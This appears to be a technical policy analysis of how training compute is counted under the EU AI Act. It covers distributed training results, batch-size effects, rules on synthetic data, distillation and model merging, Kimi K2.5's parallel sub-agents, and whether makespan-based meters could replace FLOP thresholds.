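Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with standard training on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Models of the same size saw the same number of tokens, so their training FLOP were equal by the parameter formula. These are some of the results, with DiLoCo's loss relative to that of standard training:

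| Parameters | Standard loss | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more copies raises the loss at every model size, but the penalty shrinks as the models grow. With two copies, DiLoCo overtakes standard training at 2.4 billion parameters, and Charles and colleagues report that it also did better at 4 and 10 billion, with less than a hundredth of the communication. Part of this advantage comes from the extra update DiLoCo applies every 30 steps rather than from parallelism, since DiLoCo with a single copy also beats standard training. Using eight copies instead of one still raises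 the loss of the largest model in the table by 1.5%.

These small percentages correspond to larger differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With standard training, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the FLOP and lowered the loss by only 5.4%. Interpolation between those two models shows that standard training would need about 21% less FLOP to reach the same loss as the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight copies. At 180 million parameters, the same calculation gives 36% less.

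Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million parameters, again at equal FLOP. They kept the total batch at 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 copies trained on only about 4,000 tokens per step. The loss rose with the number of copies. IsoLoCo, their improved way of combining the copies, substantially narrowed the gap to standard training. It reached a lower loss than ordinary DiLoCo, by a margin that widened as the number of copies grew.

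How often the copies synchronise matters too. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that after 10 billion training tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, was 18.65 when the copies synchronised every 100 steps, 22.67 at every 500 and 28.17 at every 1,000. Waiting 1,000 steps worsened results only slightly at 160 million parameters, but noticeably at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The reassuring trend in the table above may therefore hold only for copies that synchronise fairly often.

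Some of the damage may also not show up in the loss. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a small chatbot trained with DiLoCo matched standard training on loss in the main run but did worse after the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Switching back to standard training for those stages didn't repair the damage.

### Problems that need long chains of steps

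Parallelism affects how efficiently a run uses its FLOP. Some abilities may even depend on sequential computation, which no amount of parallel computation can replace.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim about reasoning, decision making and the modelling of physical systems. In its sudoku example, solving many easy puzzles can take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles, where many squares can be filled in independently, but not the hard one, where each square depends on others. This applies the distinction between work and critical path to a problem instead of a particular program.

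They make it precise with a class of problems called TC. A problem belongs to TC if a circuit can solve it with a number of components that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and a depth that grows only as a power of its logarithm. Adding numbers qualifies, because pairwise addition needs only 20 rounds even for a million of them. Liu and colleagues call every problem outside TC "inherently serial", and hypothesise that these four are:

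- predicting a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a simple local rule
- predicting the positions of many particles that collide or attract each other
- choosing the best actions in a long sequence of decisions
- answering mathematical questions that need many dependent steps

Parts of this have been proved. Some cellular automata, for example, are P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and if any P-complete problem were in TC, all of P would be. Earlier researchers also proved that a fixed-depth transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC that needs constant depth. Letting the model write out intermediate steps removes this limit, since each new token adds another pass. Liu and colleagues also prove that in certain decision problems even an approximately optimal strategy is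 inherently serial. For mathematical questions, they mostly offer an analogy with evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete.

All of this depends on the assumption that TC is smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but no one had proved it when the paper appeared, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question. If TC equals P, no problem in P is inherently serial in this sense, although the parallel solutions might still need an impractical number of processors.

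Even if the assumption is true, the theory is about worst cases, as Liu and colleagues state. A problem may be inherently serial in general, but a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice, and an approximate parallel solution may be good enough.

The theorems cover only models that have finished training, which leaves a further gap for training compute. Liu and colleagues looked for a similar result about training but could neither find one nor prove one. They do show that a model with 96 layers can process 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 sequential steps during the forward pass of training, because it handles all the tokens at once. Generating the same number of tokens one by one takes over 3 million sequential steps.

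There is some experimental evidence that depth can matter more than the amount of arithmetic. In a 2025 study by Aggarwal and Welleck that the paper cites, one long chain of reasoning gave better answers to mathematical questions than a vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment, on controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 4,096, even though the wide network had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. But the number of layers is part of a model's design, and training the same model on more chips doesn't change it.

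### The effect on a run above the EU threshold

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient size for an estimate. For 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula of Zhang and colleagues puts the batch size with 20% overhead at about 36 million tokens. Multiplying by five gives a critical batch size in the 2018 sense of about 180 million. The 2018 trade-off then shows how many tokens a run with small batches would need to reach the same loss:

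| Batch size (million tokens) | Steps | Equivalent small-batch tokens (trillion) | Equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,900,000 | 15.3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 | 975,000 | 14.3 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 64 | 244,000 | 11.0 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 256 | 61,000 | 4.4 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,024 | 15,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The FLOP count is 3.8 × 10²⁵ in every row. The calculation accounts for the smaller critical batch size of runs that make less progress. The run in the last row uses nearly four times the EU threshold, but training with small batches could have matched its model using about a seventh of the threshold.

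This extrapolates the formula to several hundred times as much data as the experiments behind it used, so its results, especially in the lower rows, are only a guide to the order of magnitude. The penalty could be smaller, because an earlier formula from the Chinese developer DeepSeek puts the best batch size for this run at about 100 million tokens, compared with about 20 million by Schaipp's formula. The penalty could also be larger if the critical batch size stops growing at around 17 million tokens, as it did in the OLMo models.

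For batches of 16 million tokens, as in the previous section's example, the FLOP total overstates the run by about 9%, which is less than the 30% error the Commission's guidelines allow in the FLOP estimate itself. The overstatement would reach a factor of 1.4, the average difference between the two ways of estimating FLOP, at batches of about 64 million tokens, and a factor of two at about 130 million.

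## Which parallel computations are added into one total

The choice of which computations belong to a model can change its FLOP total tenfold, whereas batches of ordinary size distort the total only slightly. While one part of a cluster trains a model, other parts may be running trial experiments, generating training data or training a second model that will later be used to train the first. A compute threshold applies to a single model, so regulators need a rule for which of these computations to include in that model's total.

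Recital 111 of the AI Act says only in broad terms which computations to add together. The JRC study and the Commission's guidelines are more specific, but they disagree on some large items.

### What belongs to a model

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

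The second question separates work that helps only this model from work that other models could also use, such as cleaning a dataset.

The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines, is broader. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For a model below that threshold, they count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

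The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The JRC study is advice from outside experts. Neither document is law, but where they differ, a provider should follow the guidelines.

| Computation | Does it count? Erben and colleagues | Does it count? European Commission |
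|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | No | No |
| Self-play games and reinforcement-learning samples | Yes | Yes, by the general rule |
| Private synthetic data | No, if other models could use it | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training a teacher model | No | No |
| Running a teacher model to train a student | Yes | Apparently, by the general rule |
| Training a reward model | No | No |
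| Merging models by averaging them | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | All training behind the combined parameters |
| Joining separate models into a mixture of experts | Only the largest model | All training behind the combined parameters |
| Using several models as an ensemble | Each model separately | No specific rule |

Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of small items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They chose 20% because the two ways of estimating FLOP each differ from their mean by about that much. This is sensible for most models, but a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could drop below the EU threshold by leaving out 19%.

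### Experiments and samples

Both documents leave out failed experiments. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier research, which also improves later models without anyone adding its compute to those models' totals. The Commission's annex leaves out compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. Otherwise, providers would have to divide years of research among individual models.

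The exclusion does leave some parallel work uncounted. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model side by side, at 10²⁵ FLOP each, and releases the best one. Under the study's rule, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer used 10²⁶. The annex is less clear about this case, since choosing the best version arguably does more than help people learn something.

By contrast, the compute used to generate training data counts even when the developer discards some of that data. In the annex's example, a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10. The provider has to count the compute for all 100, because finding the best 10 required generating the rest.

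Counting the compute used to generate training data can increase the total a lot. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a model writes its own training text and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. The Commission's total for this part of training would be 26 operations per parameter, more than four times the total without generation.

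Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out synthetic data that other models could use, even though Recital 111 names synthetic data generation explicitly. They acknowledge the conflict. Their reasons are mostly practical:

- A developer can store such data and train several models on it, so it resembles an ordinary dataset more than a part of one training run.
- It's hard to tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic and which model wrote them.
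- The same sample can cost very different amounts, depending on how many others the developer discarded.
- The generating model may belong to another company that doesn't publish its compute. UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers, used 17 different models, many of them closed.

The Commission's rule of counting every sample settles the third point but not the fourth. A provider that buys private synthetic data must also count the compute used to generate it, but may have no way of knowing that figure. The exemption for public data also seems to let a developer remove the compute used to generate its own synthetic data from the total by publishing the data.

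The two documents agree on self-play. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move by searching through possible continuations, and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on that move. Erben and colleagues count both because the program's current state determined which positions it produced, and those positions would have been much less useful to another model. Counting only the parameter updates would have included 0.2% of the arithmetic.

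Similarly, in reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, often in parallel, and learns from which attempts succeeded. All the attempts count toward the total, including the failures.

The annex excludes recomputed activations from the total, although chips do perform this arithmetic during the training run. To save memory, chips may discard activations after the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the arithmetic by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight, without changing the model. To apply the exclusion, a provider using the hardware method has to leave these repeated operations out of its utilisation figure.

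### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". This takes compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the probabilities, and to train the student. Both documents leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run it, and the annex doesn't list that compute among its exclusions.

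The omission can be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. If a teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and the same ratio held, training the student would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distillation from a larger model, Behemoth.

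If the student started from a copy of the teacher's parameters instead, the European Commission would count the teacher's training. The total therefore depends on how the student acquires the teacher's abilities. The study leaves out such helper models on the grounds that nobody knows how to convert their training compute into a share of the final model's capabilities. That problem is real, but it also applies to copied parameters.

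As with teachers, neither document counts the training of reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues make an exception when two models improve each other during training, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

Erben and colleagues also work through a case in which the rules count very little compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained its model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models wrote the answers and another graded them, and Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for both steps as reusable. They count the final training and the step in which an earlier version of Tülu calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer. Together these took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the model's total of 4 × 10²⁵. The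 average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

### Ten models in one

The largest disagreement is about models that developers train separately and then combine. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each on different data with another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total work is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. There are several ways to use the four models together:

| How the developer combines them | FLOP by the study's rules | FLOP by the annex |
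|---|---|---|
| Averages their parameters into one model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Makes them the experts of one mixture-of-experts model | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Keeps them separate and sends each question to the most suitable one | 7.5 × 10²⁴ for each | No specific rule |

(The annex doesn't mention shared bases. The table assumes that a shared base counts once, as in the study.)

For averaged models, Erben and colleagues add the compute unique to each model to the compute of their shared base. They do this even though they believe merging brings diminishing returns, so the sum overstates the merged model's capabilities. Developers also average saved copies from a single run, which adds nothing to the total because each copy continues from the one before.

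The ensemble in the last row has no new parameters, so the study doesn't add its members' totals together. Erben and colleagues argue that an ensemble mostly makes better use of abilities its members already have, and is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of them do.

For the mixture of experts, they ask whether a model that combines ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each should count as 10²⁶ FLOP. They recommend using the largest single total, 10²⁵. Since the law presumes systemic risk only *above* 10²⁵, the combined model would not cross the threshold by this count.

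Taking the maximum is the critical-path rule for parallel branches. The study keeps the FLOP, a unit of work, but combines the branches as if they were durations. If the developer then trained the combined model further, those updates would presumably count in full, so the total would be

training compute = largest branch + joint training afterwards,

just as critical paths add when one job follows another. (The result still isn't a duration, because each branch may itself run on thousands of chips.)

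Erben and colleagues base this rule on a comparison of the combined model to an ensemble, because it draws on existing abilities and does not necessarily create new ones. They warn that a developer could "hide" FLOP by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, one model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and nine of 8 × 10²⁴ total 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the rule counts only the largest model's 9 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU threshold. They accept this risk because there is no evidence that developers do this or that it would make good use of their compute. If that changed, they suggest, regulators might have to add up the FLOP of all the models.

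Under the maximum, the count also depends on whether a developer trains the parts of a model together or separately. All the arithmetic counts if a developer trains ten experts together from the start, but only a tenth counts if the developer trains them separately with the same total arithmetic and joins them at the end. The combined model may be worse than the jointly trained one, but it is probably better than a single expert.

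It is unclear why the models' compute should be added when they are averaged but not when they are combined in a mixture of experts, since only the mixture keeps every model's parameters. The study also adds the totals when a developer joins separately trained models for text and images.

The annex avoids these problems by including the training compute behind all the combined parameters, so the ten models total 10²⁶ FLOP. This probably overstates what the combined model can do. For a first filter, overcounting seems better than undercounting, because a provider can contest a count that is too high, but the Commission has to find an undercounted model on its own.

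### Epoch AI's three objections

Even if the list of computations is complete, a total counts all FLOP equally, although FLOP spent in different ways have different effects. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that compute had become a less reliable guide to capability.

A FLOP spent on reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, currently improves the model more than a FLOP spent on pre-training, the main phase in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1 is probably a version of GPT-4o with reasoning training. It scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

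Adding 10% to a model's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training would bring the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the EU threshold. Some of o1's advantage comes from longer reasoning when it answers, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

A second reason is the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Epoch AI writes that regulators largely overlook this compute. That was true of the US executive order but is only partly true in the EU, which counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Epoch's own estimates of training compute leave out synthetic data generation, so its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP could miss some that exceed the threshold under the Commission's definition.

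The third is that a model's abilities in use also depend on factors such as web search, programming tools and the computation spent on each answer. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, makes the underlying model much more capable without further training.

Pre-training used to account for 90–99% of all training compute. These estimates show how much developers have spent on other activities, as a percentage of the same model's pre-training compute:

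| Model | Activity | Compute relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuning on example answers | About 1% |
| o1 | Reasoning training | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| phi-4 | Generating synthetic data with GPT-4o | About 25% |

The Llama figure is a rough calculation by Erben and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, when reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and pre-training compute four- to fivefold a year. That pace of reasoning training can't have lasted long, since a tenfold increase from 10% brings it level with pre-training, but the share of compute outside pre-training has probably risen since.

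Epoch AI doesn't dismiss compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably remain among those with the most compute. It recommends researching better measures and combining compute with tests of the model.

### Parallel agents after training

Training thresholds exclude inference, the compute a model uses to respond to its users. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds no obligation tied to inference compute in the EU AI Act, the former US executive order or the UK's emerging code of practice. Erben and colleagues exclude it because it takes place after the developer has finished the model. A forward pass can therefore count toward the total when it produces training data but not when it answers a customer.

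Inference can partly replace training. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ FLOP in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

Attempts and subtasks can also run in parallel. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can act as a coordinator that divides a task among up to 100 copies of itself, called sub-agents. Moonshot measures the duration of such a task in "critical steps", an idea its developers took from the critical path. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, divides the task into stages. In each stage, the coordinator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. Then

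critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent).

For example, a coordinator might have to compare rents in four cities:

- In the first stage it takes one step to start four sub-agents, one per city, which need 10, 8, 7 and 5 steps.
- In the second stage it takes one step to start two sub-agents that check doubtful figures, in 6 and 4 steps.
- In the third stage it writes the answer in one step.

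The critical steps are (1 + 10) + (1 + 6) + 1 = 19. The total is (1 + 30) + (1 + 10) + 1 = 43. Changing the first stage affects the two counts differently:

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 43 |
| Two sub-agents share the 10-step city equally | 17 | 43 |
| Twenty more sub-agents take 8 steps each | 19 | 203 |

Splitting the longest subtask saves time without adding work. The twenty extra sub-agents increase the work almost fivefold, but the number of critical steps stays the same because none takes longer than the slowest city. Moonshot limits critical steps instead of total steps during training, which encourages the coordinator to divide work evenly. Creating pointless sub-agents neither helps nor hurts the coordinator under this measure.

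The number of critical steps only approximates the time taken. Every step counts the same, whether it takes a second or a minute. The measure also assumes enough chips to run all the sub-agents at once. A new stage begins only when the slowest sub-agent has finished, so the count can exceed the true critical path if some later work didn't need that sub-agent's result.

Moonshot's main test was WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from different sources. Moonshot compared how long Kimi K2.5 took to reach a given score with sub-agents and as a single agent. The score combines how many of the required items the system finds with how many of its answers are correct. Sub-agents made the system 3 times as fast at reaching 30% and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. Between those targets, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time, while the time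 with sub-agents rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the reference.

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes the same factors of 3 to 4.5 as reductions in critical steps, which it says cut elapsed time by a factor of up to 4.5. It isn't clear whether Moonshot timed the runs or inferred the times from the steps. The announcement also reports an 80% shorter runtime (a fivefold speed-up) in internal evaluations, but doesn't specify the tasks.

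Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports about 40% fewer critical steps on BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find information. This comparison uses a different baseline, a system that manages its limited memory by simpler means, such as deleting earlier results. The same page gives 33.3% accuracy with sub-agents, whereas the Kimi Team reports 78.4%, so the 40% figure may come from an earlier version.

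According to the Kimi Team, the sub-agents also raised the best WideSearch score from 72.7% to 79.0% and the BrowseComp score from 60.6% to 78.4%. Parallel work at inference can therefore increase capability as well as speed.

Critical steps don't measure the total work. If the main agent took one step and 100 sub-agents each took 15 in a single stage, the task would have 16 critical steps but 1,501 steps in total. For the later version K2.6, which can run 300 sub-agents at once, Moonshot AI tells customers that a multi-agent task uses several times as many credits as a single-agent task.

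During training, a regulator would have to count those total steps. Moonshot trains only the coordinator and keeps the sub-agents' parameters fixed, but the coordinator learns from the results they return. The sub-agents' work depends on the coordinator's current instructions, so that work passes the study's second question. It also contributes to the model's capabilities in the Commission's sense. The FLOP total would include all of it, even the work of sub-agents that finished early and added nothing to the critical steps.

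Once training is over, the number of copies a customer runs as sub-agents no longer affects the total. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Its developers trained it from a late checkpoint of an earlier model, Kimi K2, and each model's main training used about 15 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the two runs combined, excluding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is a little over half the EU threshold.

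## What a makespan meter would do to a training run

Moonshot counts critical steps so that its agents learn to finish sooner. A regulator could measure training in a similar way, by assigning each run a share of its cluster's makespan. The calculations below are new, and apply Acilan and colleagues' rules to invented schedules on clusters of realistic size.

### A run alone on its cluster

When a batch contains only one job, the makespan is that job's duration. The time-proportional, Shapley, Banzhaf and equal-split rules all charge the job that duration, so the choice between them makes no difference to a training run that has a cluster to itself.

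Take a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is close to that of an H100. Larger clusters usually get less out of each chip, so the table assumes that utilisation falls as the cluster grows:

| Chips | Utilisation | Days for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP possible in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 42% | 511 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 16,384 | 40% | 67 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
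| 100,000 | 35% | 13 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |

For 16,384 chips, the duration is 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. Meta's real run took about 78 days, partly because the chips weren't always training at full pace. If the batch size stays the same, every cluster produces the same model, but the meter records 511 days for the smallest cluster and 13 days for the largest.

Clusters of all these sizes exist. Erben and colleagues list the 2,048 H800 chips behind DeepSeek-V3, Meta's 16,384 H100s, and xAI's cluster in Memphis, which reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024.

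Suppose a law put extra duties on every training run longer than 30 days. A developer with 2,048 chips would reach the limit at less than a quarter of the EU's FLOP threshold, while a developer with 100,000 chips could use nine times that threshold and stay exempt. The law would also cover a university that trains on 64 chips for 40 days. At 40% utilisation, that run would use only about 9 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. Heim and Koessler list sparing small developers as an advantage of FLOP thresholds. A threshold in days would burden those developers and weigh least on the owners of the largest clusters.

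In practice nobody would train for 511 days. Erben and colleagues say leading runs usually last two to four months, and think it unlikely that any run will ever take more than a year. Developers with small clusters train smaller models instead. This makes duration an even worse filter, because runs of very different sizes then take about equally long. In 90 days, the smallest cluster in the table can do 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest can do 2.7 × 10²⁶, which is 41 times as much, but a makespan meter would measure 90 days for both.

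Blockchains avoid this problem by calculating how long the work would take on a prescribed machine instead of timing it. A regulator could do the same and convert every run into days on a reference cluster, say 16,384 chips at 40% utilisation. Llama's run would then count as 67 days whoever ran it, and 10²⁵ FLOP would always count as 17.7 days. This would be fair to owners of small clusters, but it would only restate the FLOP count in another unit.

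The reference machine could also have unlimited chips, and the metered time would then be the length of the critical path. For the 120-layer, Llama-sized run in an earlier section, this was about 70 minutes with batches of 16 million tokens, and it would be 4.7 hours with batches of 4 million. A developer could cut the metered time by three-quarters by using the larger batches, with little harm to the model. Making each layer wider would add parameters and FLOP without increasing the metered time.

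### Two jobs on a shared cluster

A makespan meter differs more from a stopwatch when several jobs share a machine, which can happen even with very large runs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips of a 24,000-chip cluster, so a third of the cluster was free for other work. If other jobs had filled that third for all 67 days in the example, a meter that divided the makespan in proportion to chip time would have attributed only about 45 days to the Llama run.

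A smaller example shows the details. A cluster of 100,000 chips has two equal halves, each of which trains at 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Job A needs ten days on one half, and job B needs six days on the other. They belong to different companies. The makespan is ten days, and the jobs take 16 days of half-cluster time between them, so the time-proportional charges are

- A: 10 × 10/16 = 6.25 days
- B: 10 × 6/16 = 3.75 days.

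After B finishes, another customer runs job C on the same half for four days. C ends when A does, so the makespan is still ten days. The total half-cluster time is now 20 days, so A's charge falls to 10 × 10/20 = 5 days, although A has not changed.

The other makespan rules give different figures:

| Measure | A (with B) | B (with A) | A (with B and C) | B (with A and C) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
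| Training FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Time-proportional (days) | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley (days) | 7 | 3 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Equal split (days) | 5 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Time saved by removal (days) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With only A and B, the Shapley charge for A is seven days, the average of ten (if A comes first) and four (if it comes after B). With C in the batch, A adds ten days if it comes first, four if it comes after B alone, six after C alone, and four after both. Averaged over all six orders, A's charge is then 6.33 days.

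Adding A after B and C lengthens the makespan by four days because the calculation reschedules every smaller batch. Without A, job C could move to the empty half and run alongside B, so the two would finish in six days. If C could only use B's half, they would need ten days, A would add nothing to them, and its Shapley charge would fall to 5. The charge for A therefore depends on where someone else's job, C, could have run in a hypothetical schedule without A.

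Of the makespan rules in the table, only charging for the time saved by removal gives A the same figure with and without C, but it charges for just four of the ten days.

Suppose the law sets a threshold of six days under the time-proportional rule. A exceeds the threshold when only B is running alongside it, and drops below it when C joins. A's training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases, one and a half times the EU threshold.

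A's owner could also cause this deliberately by running a useless four-day job on the idle half. This would not save on fees, because the owner would pay for 5 days for A and 2 for the filler, a total of 7 instead of the original 6.25. Acilan and colleagues call this protection set inclusion. It works for fees because someone who submits several jobs cares about their total charge. But a compute threshold applies to each model separately, so the filler's charge would not count toward A's. The regulator could add up all of a company's jobs, but then a company with many small models would cross the threshold too.

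There is also no obvious batch to measure. A blockchain finishes one block before it starts the next, but a data centre runs continuously, so somebody has to decide where each batch ends. If each day counted as its own batch, the first six days would be split equally between A and B, and the last four would be assigned to A alone. A's total would then be 7 days instead of 6.25.

Where the cluster ends matters just as much. If the two halves counted as separate clusters, A's charge would be ten days. A US export rule of November 2026 draws a similar line for chip capacity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule treats data centres as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

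Finally, the blockchain model assumes that a job stays on one thread from start to finish. Training runs can spread over more chips, and can stop and resume later from a saved copy. If A took over the whole cluster for five days at the same utilisation and B then had it for three, the makespan would be eight days and A's charge would be 5. A's owner would have cut the charge by a fifth by going first with more chips.

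### Both meters as filters

A threshold should rest on something the developer knows before training. Total FLOP can be estimated from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The duration of a lone run is a little harder to predict because it also depends on the cluster. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling machine-learning systems, reproduces Meta's Llama run with an efficiency factor of 0.42. The factor accounts for slow chips, uneven loads, pauses to save the model and overheating, which the tool's communication model doesn't represent. Someone planning a new cluster has to estimate that factor. Training times also vary so much that MLCommons repeats its benchmark runs several times.

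Still, these uncertainties are modest. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama's training by only about 1%. They also suggest that providers notifying the Commission include a minimum and a maximum planned duration. A developer who can estimate FLOP by the hardware method can also estimate duration, since it is one of that method's inputs.

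The charge for a share of a makespan is much less certain. On a machine with two equal halves, the time-proportional charge for a ten-day job can be anything from 5 to 10 days. In the example, A is charged 10 days when it runs alone, 6.25 with B, and 5 with B and C. On a cluster with ten equal parts, the range would be 1 to 10 days. The charge is known only once the batch is complete, so a provider might learn only after training a model that it had crossed the threshold. No rule can avoid this uncertainty if the charges must sum to the makespan.

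The measure should also be hard to lower without making the model worse. Moving the Llama-sized run from 16,384 chips to 100,000 cuts its duration by 81% and raises the chip-hours by 14%. That could be a cheap way for a developer close to a threshold to avoid the extra duties, especially since the model would be ready sooner. Cutting the FLOP by 81% would normally produce a much weaker model.

Long chains of sequential steps may matter for some abilities, but neither FLOP totals nor elapsed time measures their length. The run takes the same number of steps on 16,384 chips as on 100,000 if the batch size is the same. A regulator who cared about sequential steps could ask for the number of steps directly.

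### What an inspector would need to see

Duration does have one clear advantage, which is that it's easy to check. A cloud company's records show when a customer's chips were in use. For a lone run, the inspector needs a start date, an end date, and a rule for pauses. Measuring FLOP takes more information, and dividing a makespan takes more still:

| Measure | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
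| Duration of a lone run | Start and end dates, and a rule for pauses |
| FLOP, hardware method | Number and type of chips, number format, hours, average utilisation |
| FLOP, parameter method | Active parameters and training tokens for each phase |
| Time-proportional share | The length of every job in the batch, and the makespan |
| Shapley share | Every job's length and needs, which jobs can overlap, and a copy of the scheduler |
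| Critical path | The graph of the computation: layers, steps, and which operations wait for which |

The records needed to count FLOP all concern the developer's own run, and averages are good enough. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept average utilisation and total running time instead of per-chip logs, because chips in a large cluster fail so often that such logs would be unwieldy.

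To verify A's makespan charge, an inspector needs more than averages: they also have to know how long B and C took and, for the Shapley rule, whether C could have run anywhere else. The cloud company has this information and A's owner doesn't, but the company would have to disclose details of other customers' work, and those customers may have no AI models that the law covers.

Under the Shapley rule, the inspector would also have to recalculate the makespans of smaller batches. If the operator had changed the scheduler since, the inspector would need the old version to do this.

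A critical-path measure isn't affected by other customers' jobs, but it requires the training run's job graph. That graph would reveal the number of layers, the batch size and how the developer divides the model across chips, details of the kind that the hardware method for counting FLOP keeps private.

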